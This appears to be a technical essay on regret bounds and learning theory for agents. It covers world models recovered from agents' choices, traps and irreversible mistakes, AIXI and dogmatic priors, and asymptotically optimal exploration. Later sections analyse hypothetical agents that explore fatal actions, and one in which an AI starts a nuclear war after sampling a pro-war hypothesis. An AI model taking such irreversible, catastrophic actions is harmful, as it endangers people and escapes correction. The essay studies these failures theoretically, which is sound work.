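A made-up example shows why the mixing matters. An agent looks after distant patients and sees only a monitor, which always shows that they are well. In universe 1, which has probability 0.9, the monitor is right. In universe 2, it is broken and the patients are ill. The agent can do nothing or send a doctor, who would cure any illness but at some cost. Neither action changes what the monitor shows.

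| Action | Utility in universe 1 | Utility in universe 2 | Expected utility given the observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Send a doctor | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The replacement does not change what an agent that maximises expected utility will choose. Under either version of utility, leaving things alone has an expected utility of 0.9 and sending a doctor has 0.85. But after the replacement, each action has the same score in both universes, so leaving things alone has zero regret in universe 2, although its regret there under the original utility is 0.85. A theorem that guaranteed low regret in every universe would hold for the new utility but would not help the patients in universe 2, because their score now mostly reflects what would have happened in universe 1.

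A Bayesian can reply that no agent could tell the two universes apart, so it makes sense to act on the average. That is a good reason to keep the average if one trusts the prior, but it does not make the result a guarantee for universe 2. Without the replacement, the minimax agent would send a doctor with probability about 0.85, because this lowers the regret in both universes to about 0.13.

### Criticism of the natural-abstractions programme

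Natural latents grew out of Wentworth's hypothesis that many kinds of minds learn similar concepts because the world has a structure that makes those concepts useful. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) is the most detailed critique, and several of its objections concern what a regret bound would normally provide.

One objection is that the theorems available at the time often described an infinite limit, such as the information that survives at an infinite distance. Most useful concepts matter only at some finite range. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could affect another galaxy. The 2025 theorem partly addresses this objection because it applies to a finite number of observations and has explicit error terms. However, it doesn't give the rate at which learners come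 to satisfy its conditions.

Jenner and colleagues also pointed out that no theorem showed that training or natural selection would lead agents to use these concepts. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim that needed testing. The critics agreed that experiments might be the better route, but noted that there had been no major ones two years after Wentworth announced the project. Wentworth and Lorell later argued informally that such concepts should be common, because a system that has to predict one part of the world from another, and can pass only limited information between the two, will tend to keep a natural latent, the smallest summary sufficient for the prediction.

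This argument concerns prediction, but an agent's goals also affect which distinctions are worth storing in its limited memory. The programme's answer, as Jenner and colleagues present it, is that agents with many different goals need to predict much the same things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading. It can ignore the movement of each of the cat's hairs, which has no predictable effect on the mouse, and it could do so under most other goals. This answer is plausible for large, stable features of the world, but it doesn't bound how much reward an agent loses by remembering only those features.

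Another objection is that these results ignore how hard the translation is to compute. Some functions, such as those used in cryptography, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores Alice's concept scrambled by such a function, his latent determines hers completely and the translation error is zero bits, yet nobody could carry out the translation. The regret bound for rewards that depend on Alice's latent has the same weakness, because it assumes an agent with unlimited computing power.

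The results also depend on how one divides the world into variables. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so the position of either reveals which side both are on. If one instead records their centre of mass and the distance between them, the two numbers no longer share that information. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires only that the agents agree on some way of dividing up the observations, but doesn't explain how they would come to agree.

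One of the three critics later wrote that they stood by the objections, although a discussion with Wentworth had suggested that the two sides did not disagree very much. Another reviewer of the critique wanted more engagement with learning theory. This reviewer argued that if all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, one has to study which abstractions are learnable and how much data and computation that takes. The reviewer conjectured that two agents in the same universe with similar information should come to hold similar beliefs, with an error that goes to zero as they learn. A proof would show only that the agents believe in the same world, and they could still divide it into different concepts.

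## Must an agent with low regret hold probabilistic beliefs?

The results about shared concepts assume that agents have probability distributions, but an agent can have low regret without storing a prior. Under extra conditions, though, the agent must behave as if it had one, or an observer can recover accurate predictions about the environment from its choices.

### The complete class theorem

One policy *dominates* another if its expected utility is at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem. In its simplest form, for finitely many environments and agents that can randomise, it states that every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

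With two environments, the proof can be drawn as a graph in which each policy is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in environments 1 and 2. In the A/B/S example, A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and S at (0.6, 0.6). Randomising between two policies gives the points on the line between them, so the available policies fill a triangle. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives the point (0.5, 0.5), which S dominates. The undominated policies lie on the two edges that meet at S.

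If environment 1 has probability w, all points (x, y) with the same expected utility wx + (1 − w)y lie on a straight line. Lines further up and to the right have higher expected utility, so the Bayes-optimal policies lie where the triangle meets the furthest line that touches it, called a supporting line.

For any undominated point, the points that are better in both environments form a region above and to the right of it that doesn't overlap the triangle. Both regions are convex, so some straight line through the point separates them. That line can't slope upwards, or it would cut into the region of better points. Its two coefficients therefore have the same sign, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a prior. With more environments, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane.

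| Policy | Probabilities of environment 1 for which it is Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|
| A | 0.6 to 1 |
| Any mixture of A and S | 0.6 |
| S | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Any mixture of S and B | 0.4 |
| B | 0 to 0.4 |
| Any mixture of A and B | None |

### Why "some prior" is weaker than "the agent's beliefs"

An agent that plays S might think the two environments equally likely, or it might have minimised its worst-case regret without considering probabilities. The theorem supplies a prior in either case, so we can't infer from that prior's existence how the agent made its choice.

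The prior can also be badly wrong. An agent that always plays B is undominated, but in environment 1 it has the largest possible regret. Someone who sees only that an agent plays A also can't tell whether it thinks environment 2 is unlikely or thinks little is at stake there. If all the utilities in environment 2 were half as large, A would be Bayes-optimal whenever environment 1 had a probability of at least 3/7, instead of 0.6.

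The theorem has a stronger implication for sequential decisions. A Bayes-optimal policy must remain optimal under the posterior after every history it could reach under the prior. An undominated agent therefore acts as if it were updating by Bayes' rule, even if it only follows a fixed list of instructions.

However, low regret doesn't guarantee that an agent is undominated. Suppose an agent in the repeated A/B/S problem learns which action is best but then plays S once for no reason. Over a million rounds, this mistake raises its average regret by only 0.0000004, yet an otherwise identical agent that avoids the mistake dominates it. In very broad classes of environments, the theorem is uninformative because every policy is undominated, as the next section explains.

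### Low regret after interventions

The prior in Wald's theorem may be unrelated to the real environment. A newer group of theorems concerns what an agent must know about its actual environment to perform well.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about an agent whose decision doesn't affect its surroundings, such as a guess about whether a lamp in another room is on. The theorem assumes that we know what the agent would do after each possible intervention on those surroundings. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every intervention on individual variables, and after every random mixture of these, then for almost all such problems its choices determine an approximate causal model. The model covers everything that affects the agent's utility, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

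The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct guess about the lamp, and the experimenter switches the lamp off with probability λ. If the lamp would otherwise be on with probability p, it is now on with probability (1 − λ)p. If an optimal agent changes its guess from "on" to "off" at λ = 0.375, then p is 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

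Interventions also reveal the direction of cause and effect. The reading on a light meter in the room is good evidence about the lamp unless someone has set the needle by hand. An agent with low regret in both situations must treat the two readings differently.

Each intervention creates a new environment, so the premise bounds the agent's regret in every environment of a very rich class. It also assumes that the agent responds to the correct intervention each time, so the regret excludes any losses from finding out which environment it is in. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

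### Reading a model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. The environment has finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

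The premise is that the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to some depth, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

To see how this reveals the environment, suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability p. Its policy is deterministic, and its goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in n pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. The robot must commit with its first action, so the button it presses shows which outcome its policy favours.

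An experimenter can give the robot this goal with each value of k and note the value at which it switches from blue to red. If p is 0.3 and n is 100, the door opens at most 29 times with probability 0.46 and at most 30 times with probability 0.55. An optimal robot therefore switches at k = 30. The experimenter then estimates p as (k − ½)/n, which is 0.295.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 can press the wrong button, but only when the two chances are close. It must still change at 29, 30 or 31, so the estimate is between 0.285 and 0.305. In general, for goals of depth d, the error is at most

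√(2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))).

A hundred pushes correspond to a depth of 201, because each push takes two sub-goals and pressing the button takes one. The table gives the bound for p = ½, where it is largest.

| Goal depth | No failures | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2,001 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.05 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 2,001 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 201. But a competent agent may still know little about rare events, which matters if the event is a serious accident. For an event with probability 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability.

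The argument requires goals that depend on more than the agent's next step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its next step will settle, we can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from its policy, even if that policy is perfect. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

The recovered model is also less than a set of Bayesian beliefs, because it gives probabilities for what happens next in one environment, while a prior is a distribution over many environments. The robot might do badly in any other environment. The theorem shows that the robot's policy contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct the model, but not that the robot plans with it.

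Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a random policy. Their method recovers the true probabilities. If one assumes that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. This use of the method measures an agent's beliefs but assumes that the agent has them.

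### An experiment with agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

| Training steps | Mean error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
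|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth and amount of training, so the theorem's premise was false and its bound did not apply. The estimates were still fairly accurate for well-trained agents. The mean error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth that an agent could handle with an average regret of 0.04.

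This is evidence that the method can work when an agent does well on average but not on every goal. It isn't evidence that agents without explicit models develop hidden ones, because all these agents chose their actions using a learned model. That probably also explains why deeper questions stopped helping, since any error left after the method had recovered an agent's model was the agent's own.

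### Average regret instead of worst-case regret

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only low average regret over goals like the robot's and allows the agent to randomise. The proof treats each goal as a bet. Betting on the less likely side adds almost no regret when the two sides have chances of 0.51 and 0.49, but a lot when they have chances of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent with low average regret therefore rarely bets on the less likely side when the chances are far apart.

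If the average regret is r and each goal involves n attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + r/c, plus a term of order 1/n.

The constants t and c depend on how clear a question must be to count. If one side must have a chance of at least 0.75, t is about 1.7 and c about 0.67. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is about 0.047.

How accurate that is depends on the number of states. With 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states average 1/20, so estimating zero for every transition gives an average error of 0.05. Since c is always below 1, the bound can't be lower than the error of this uninformative estimate unless the average regret is below one over the number of states. If most transitions are very unlikely, an agent can keep its average regret low by always betting that a transition is rare.

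As with unlikely environments, a small average error allows large errors on individual transitions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, each of the 2,000 transitions counts for 1/2,000 of the average, so an average error of 0.047 is compatible with being completely wrong about more than 90 of them.

Nayebi also shows that agents that can't see the whole state need memory. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.9 if a light was green a minute ago and 0.1 if it was red. An agent that has forgotten the colour must bet the same way in both cases. Averaged over the two cases, it wins half the time, when it could have won 90 per cent of the time. An agent with low enough regret must therefore distinguish the two histories in its memory.

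Such bets don't reveal how confident the agent is. A perfect agent bets on the door opening whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that the same bets can be optimal on every test in two environments with different probabilities. An experimenter can estimate the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the door and a lottery with known odds, and varying those odds. With K evenly spaced odds and average regret r, the average squared error is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten odds and an average regret of 0.005, the bound gives a typical error of about 0.11.

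This is close to how statisticians elicit a person's subjective probabilities. But here too the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so it recovers approximately the true probabilities.

### How much do the goals themselves demand?

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the worst-case theorem to randomising agents with a failure rate below one half. At one half, an agent could flip a coin to choose its first action for every either-or goal, and we could infer nothing from its choices.

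The same paper extends the result to agents that can't tell any of the states apart, which seems paradoxical. Cifuentes explains that the best policy for these agents on the test goals is to choose the right first action and then wander at random until the required events have happened. There is no time limit, so the agent isn't penalized for wandering. The goals also refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying environment. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

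The worst-case premise may be unrealistic for long goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent that reacts only to the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is consistent with this result because it fixes a maximum depth, but its premise becomes harder to meet at the depths where its bound is most informative.

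Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For p = ½ and a failure rate of 0.1, their error bound at depth 100 is about 0.037, about half the 0.075 from the earlier theorem. At depth 10,000, their bound is still about 0.031, while the earlier one has fallen to 0.0075. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can show where an agent is reliable in a simulator the tester already understands, but it can't discover the dynamics of an unknown environment.

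An agent with a single goal needs to know far less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider environments with n states and m actions. They prove that under a uniform prior over these environments, the best policy for one reward function carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. Under this prior, all mⁿ policies are equally likely to be the best one, because relabelling the actions can turn any policy into any other. With 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy carries about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

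Most practical agents probably fall somewhere in between. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents able to carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial world models that cover the states and actions relevant to those intentions. In the paper's tabletop robotics tests, planning with partial models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones.

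### Low regret without a posterior

Some of the best-known learning algorithms have no prior and never compute a posterior. UCB1, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm for bandit problems, records each arm's average payoff and how many times it has pulled that arm. Before each choice, it adds √(2 ln t / m) to each arm's average, where t is the total number of pulls so far and m is the number of pulls of that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest sum.

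In the earlier example, arm 1 has won 6 times out of 10 and arm 2 once out of 2. Their totals are 1.30 and 2.08, so UCB1 pulls arm 2, whereas Thompson sampling would more often pull arm 1. UCB1's worst-case regret over n rounds with k arms is of order √(kn ln n), within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The proof uses probability to show that an arm's true average rarely exceeds its total, but the algorithm only computes the totals and compares them.

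UCB1 also learns little about bad arms. Over a million rounds, it pulls an arm only about 110 times if the arm's average payoff is 0.5 below the best arm's. That is enough to identify the arm as bad, but it leaves an error of several percentage points in the arm's estimated payoff. A more precise estimate would not help if the only goal is to earn reward.

Exponential weights, the update rule from the concentration game, is a harder case because it has the same form as Bayes' rule, but its weights are still difficult to interpret as beliefs. The learning rate that gives the best standard bound depends on the length of the game. Suppose there are two actions, and action 1's total loss so far is 20 lower than action 2's. On this evidence, action 1 gets a weight of 99 per cent with the best rate for a 100-round game, but only 62 per cent with the best rate for a 10,000-round game. How long someone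 plans to play shouldn't affect how confident they are that action 1 is better. Xu and Zeevi's algorithmic beliefs are even less like ordinary beliefs about the world, since their agent computes a new one each round to guard against the worst case.

Wald's theorem still applies to all these algorithms when there are finitely many environments, actions, observations and rounds. If UCB1 is undominated, it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Otherwise, some Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, though computing that policy could be far harder than running UCB1.

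### Prediction as a means

Kosoy has remarked that a regret bound refers only to expected utility, not to prediction. However, the algorithms she uses to prove such bounds do make predictions, because they rely on posterior sampling, the idea behind Thompson sampling. She considers this role for prediction justified because it helps the agent gain utility and is not a separate requirement. She also notes that Bayesian regret is defined in terms of a prior. A proof that uses posterior sampling shows that an agent can achieve low regret by using probabilistic beliefs, but such beliefs are not necessary, since UCB1 achieves low regret without them.

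If an agent has low regret on sufficiently varied, multi-step goals, some true predictions can be recovered from its choices. If it is undominated in a finite class, it behaves as if it were Bayesian. Neither condition implies that the agent stores an explicit prior. No condition on behaviour alone could imply this, because a table listing what any given agent does after each history would have exactly the same regret as the agent.

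Such a table would usually be far too large to build. With two arms that either win or lose, about a trillion histories are possible after 20 rounds, so a real agent needs a more compact summary. But knowing what is in the summary may not settle whether the agent has beliefs. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over each arm's chance of winning needs to remember only each arm's wins and losses. UCB1 can run on the same four numbers and differs only in how it uses them to choose an arm.

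## What can be guaranteed when some mistakes are irreversible?

UCB1 can keep testing an arm that looks bad because a bad pull loses at most one round's payoff. Most regret bounds rely on mistakes doing this little damage. If one action can destroy all later value, even a class of two environments may have no useful regret bound, although an agent with a prior can still maximise expected utility.

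### Two buttons

In the 2018 discussion with Taylor, Kosoy described a panel with two buttons. One sends the agent to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent can only find out which by pressing one. If the agent presses neither within a minute, it goes to hell anyway. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per day forever in heaven and 0 in hell. Button A leads to heaven in environment X, and button B does in environment Y.

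If a policy presses A with probability q and B otherwise, its average regret is 1 − q in X and q in Y. These add up to 1, so its average regret is at least ½ in one of the two environments, however long the horizon is. A wrong first action adds 1 to the total regret every day here, whereas in the repeated A/B/S problem it added 1 only once.

An agent with a prior does not have this difficulty. If it gives X a probability of 0.9, it presses A and has an expected utility of 0.9 a day. Its Bayesian regret stays at 0.1 a day however long it runs, because it learns which environment it is in only when it is too late to use that knowledge.

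An action that an agent has never tried might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

A trap is an action that loses long-term value, not simply a state with no way out. Kosoy drew this distinction in reply to Taylor, who objected that a ban on traps would exclude every world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, where nothing can return from high entropy to low. If nobody can avoid the heat death of the universe, no action that leads there is a trap. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that traps may be especially common where there are other agents, because other agents have memories. For example, one broken promise could end a partnership for good.

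Theorists usually make assumptions that avoid the problem. Some assume that the environment is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm for such processes with finitely many states. Its regret after T steps grows like K ln T, where K depends on the environment, and no reasonable algorithm can have a smaller K. The paper leaves open what happens without the assumption. Other theorists reset the agent to its starting state after each episode, or compare each episode only with the best result still possible when it began. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that algorithms designed for such standards eventually enter every trap they encounter if the class of environments is general enough.

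### Moving the uncertainty into the environment

Now suppose there is only one environment, Z, in which a hidden fair coin decides which button leads to heaven. Every policy that presses a button has an expected utility of ½ a day. No policy can do better, so these policies all have zero regret and there is no trap.

An agent in Z has the same prospects as an agent that thinks X and Y equally likely, because for any policy, each possible sequence of observations has the same probability in both cases.

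| | X or Y, with even odds | Z, with the coin inside |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of pressing either button | ½ | ½ |
| Oracle's expected utility | 1 | ½ |
| Bayesian regret | ½ | 0 |
| Avoidable part of the regret | 0 | 0 |

The only difference is that the oracle knows whether the environment is X or Y, but if the environment is Z it knows only that the coin is fair. Regret therefore depends on which uncertainty a theorist treats as ignorance about the environment and which as chance within it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. An agent with sublinear Bayesian regret eventually learns all it needs to know about the environment, but it can still face any amount of chance.

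A designer could make any trap disappear by merging hypotheses in this way, without making the agent safer. A low regret bound is therefore reassuring only if one also knows how well the best policy does in each environment. Expected utility doesn't have this ambiguity, because it depends only on the overall mixture of environments.

### AIXI and its prior

AIXI averages over every computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on the Legg–Hutter intelligence score. Hutter's earlier result implies that AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

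Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy has the second property in this class, so the property doesn't distinguish between policies. For policy R to dominate policy P, the two must choose different actions after some history. But the class contains an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes P's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. P does better than R there, so R doesn't dominate P. The environment is computable even if P is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

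AIXI's high average score depends on the prior used to calculate it. For any computable policy P, Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow P. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows P, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. If the remaining weight is about 1 per cent, the expected value of deviating is at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will follow P as long as the expected value of following it is above this.

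Like the agent that never lifts its arm, AIXI gets no evidence against this prior while it acts as the prior requires, and such a prior can make it behave in almost any way. For instance, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half. A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI playing any slot machine that sometimes pays out.

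Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory test for a natural one. One could require that short programs be enough to translate between the programming languages behind two priors, but a dogmatic prior can pass this test. For a 1 per cent dogma, the dogmatic language needs only seven extra bits to run programs from the ordinary one. In the other direction, most of the extra length is the description of P, which is short for a policy like "do nothing". The requirement also assumes that someone has already chosen a good reference language.

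The choice of language does much less harm in prediction, where it changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. A forecaster sees the outcome whatever it predicted, but AIXI may never try the action that would prove it wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can ease this problem.

### Optimal from here on

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that traps make sublinear regret impossible in general environments, so theorists have studied a weaker standard. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the value it can expect from its current position approaches the best value available from that position. In the strong version, the gap between these two values goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, the gap's average over time goes to zero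 with probability 1, and in a third version, the gap's expected value goes to zero.

This standard ignores how the agent reached its current state. An agent that has pressed the wrong button counts as optimal from then on, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Kosoy's definition of a learnable class avoids this by letting the horizon grow and always measuring regret from the start, so an early mistake still counts.

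Even so, Bayes-optimal agents can fail to meet the weaker standard. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it always gives 0. The agent values each step's reward at 0.9 times the previous step's.

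At the start, trying action 1 is worthwhile because it has a 25 per cent chance of yielding a reward immediately, which makes the plan worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never yield a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts yielding a reward at step 150, the agent loses 0.5 on every step after that.

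Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Thompson sampling avoids this failure. Their agent samples an environment, follows the best policy for that environment for as far ahead as rewards matter much to it, and then samples again. Its expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment.

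The true environment's probability doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent keeps drawing that environment and learns how much the best policy for it earns. The agent also sometimes draws environments in which other policies would earn more, follows those policies, and finds out whether they do. It can keep making bad mistakes forever, but they become rarer, at a rate the theorem doesn't specify.

Leike and colleagues also obtained sublinear regret for environments that are *recoverable*. In a recoverable environment, an agent that behaves as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the best policy can do almost as well from that point as one that behaved perfectly throughout, and the difference vanishes as t grows. An environment with a hell isn't recoverable, because the agent can't get out. With ordinary discounting, where the agent always looks equally far ahead, the environment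 must allow faster and faster recovery. The assumption is milder if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In an example from the same paper, one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1. Among n other arms, one gives exactly 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If n = 1,000 and the known arm gives 0.999, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the known arm every time and has a total regret of 1 over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and has a regret of about 500.

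### Curiosity killed the cat

Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this, assuming that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. They showed that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

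The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything forever. Suppose it stopped trying something after n attempts. Some computable environment matches the true one until attempt n + 1, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has to approach optimal behaviour in that environment too, so it can't stop after n attempts.

Now suppose the event is the agent's destruction. If there is always some recognisable opportunity with at least a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent will keep taking such opportunities, and its chance of surviving 500 of them is at most 0.7 per cent. It can avoid this fate only if the opportunities eventually stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated. An advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other powers too.

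A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers weak asymptotic optimality. According to Cohen and colleagues, the conclusions hold for all the asymptotically optimal agents that existed at the time, including Thompson sampling, even in a world with a heaven. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He was right not to try, even though he may have missed a great deal by never finding out. By the same reasoning, they regard AIXI's refusal to keep exploring as reasonable.

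The latest optimality result in this field has the same drawback, since its agent takes a random action with a fixed probability at every step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces this agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment and directly predicts the future reward from each action. Its value comes within any chosen ε of optimal in the limit, provided that its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards. No deterministic policy can do this for every ε below ¼, so AIXI, which is deterministic, cannot.

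Suppose that probability is 1 per cent and there are ten actions, one of which is always fatal. The agent then takes the fatal action with probability at least 0.001 per step, so its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below one in 20,000. The theorem still holds if the agent dies, because after that no choice of actions would do better.

### A five per cent chance that war is good

Taylor illustrated the problem with an AI that samples from its beliefs and gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. In each learning period, the AI has a 5 per cent chance of drawing that hypothesis and starting a war. If its beliefs don't change, it is more likely than not to have started one after 14 periods. An agent with the same beliefs that maximised expected utility would start one only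 if the supposed benefit were at least 19 times as large as the harm.

Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first. Its initial policy leans towards the likelier view that war is bad, so it would lose value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis were true than if it were false, and the agent would drop the hypothesis under which it was doing so badly. She suggested that one might formalise this as the search for a fixed point.

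This reply changes the algorithm, because Bayes' rule lowers the probability of hypotheses that predict observations badly, not of those that imply the agent is missing an opportunity. The pro-war hypothesis may predict peacetime well. Discarding it is a form of optimism about the agent's current course, and would be a mistake if the hypothesis were true. Discarding it does prevent the war in Taylor's example, but Kosoy offered no theorem that this would prevent disasters in general.

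Kosoy was looking for a condition under which agents can learn enough to handle a trap before they reach it. People, for example, know that nuclear war is a bad idea without having to start one. Evolution, human societies and individual people might each explore safely because of what the previous stage had learned. Taylor had no objection to the research but doubted that our world meets such a condition, because most species have gone extinct and avoiding nuclear war takes constant thought. Kosoy accepted that the condition is hard to state without assuming that the prior is learnable.

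### The password game

A regret bound can also fail without any traps. In the earlier password game, the agent types one binary digit per step. A 20-digit password takes half a million attempts on average, or ten million steps. After that, the agent earns 1 per step for as long as it leaves the password in place.

One might hope for a regret bound of the form

K^a × D^b × T^c, with c below 1,

where K is the length of the environment's description, D is the *diameter* (the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other) and T is the horizon. K is the amount the agent has to learn, and Russo and Van Roy's bandit bound, which grows like the square root of the prior's entropy, makes such a formula look plausible. In the password game both K and D are only about n, the number of digits.

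The table shows the regret, averaged over passwords, when the agent has tried half of them. It uses a = b = 1 and c = ½, and omits constants and the fixed part of the description.

| Digits | Steps so far | Average regret | Hoped-for bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 million | 7.9 million | 1.3 million |
| 40 | 22 trillion | 16 trillion | 7.5 billion |

The regret grows in proportion to T, and T grows exponentially with n, so for long enough passwords the regret exceeds any constant times any power of n times T^c. Standard bounds for Markov decision processes avoid this contradiction because they also grow with the number of states, which is about two million for a 20-digit password.

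Merging all the passwords into one environment that picks a password at random would remove the regret, as the hidden coin did for the two buttons. The best search policy would then have zero regret but would still need ten million steps on average. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests a compromise that splits an environment's description into a structured part and a random part. The environment's *sophistication* is the length of the structured part in a description close to the shortest possible. A bound could then set a strict limit on the loss from learning the rules of the game and a looser one on the loss from searching for the password. Nobody has yet proved such a bound.

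### Why planning around traps is hard

The Bayesian standard is easy to apply to the two-button problem, but in larger problems the Bayes-optimal policy can be very hard to compute. If all mistakes are reversible, the agent doesn't need that exact policy. It can use posterior sampling instead, which leads to some unnecessary mistakes, but the share of reward lost to them approaches zero in the long run.

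When there are traps, an agent can lose everything through one unnecessary mistake, so it has to work out in advance which tests to make, in what order, and what to do after each result. If it starts with 30 deterministic hypotheses, any of about a billion sets of them could remain after its observations, and a full plan may have to cover each set. Even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in such cases.

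NP-hardness doesn't rule out every useful approximation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes measuring how much of the possible improvement over a fixed policy an efficient algorithm can achieve. It also describes *metacognitive* agents, which can run programs and learn from their outputs. Running a program is usually harmless, so such an agent could safely learn a lot about computation and use that knowledge to plan better in a world where actions can do harm. Both ideas are research directions that don't yet have a main theorem.

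### Asking for help

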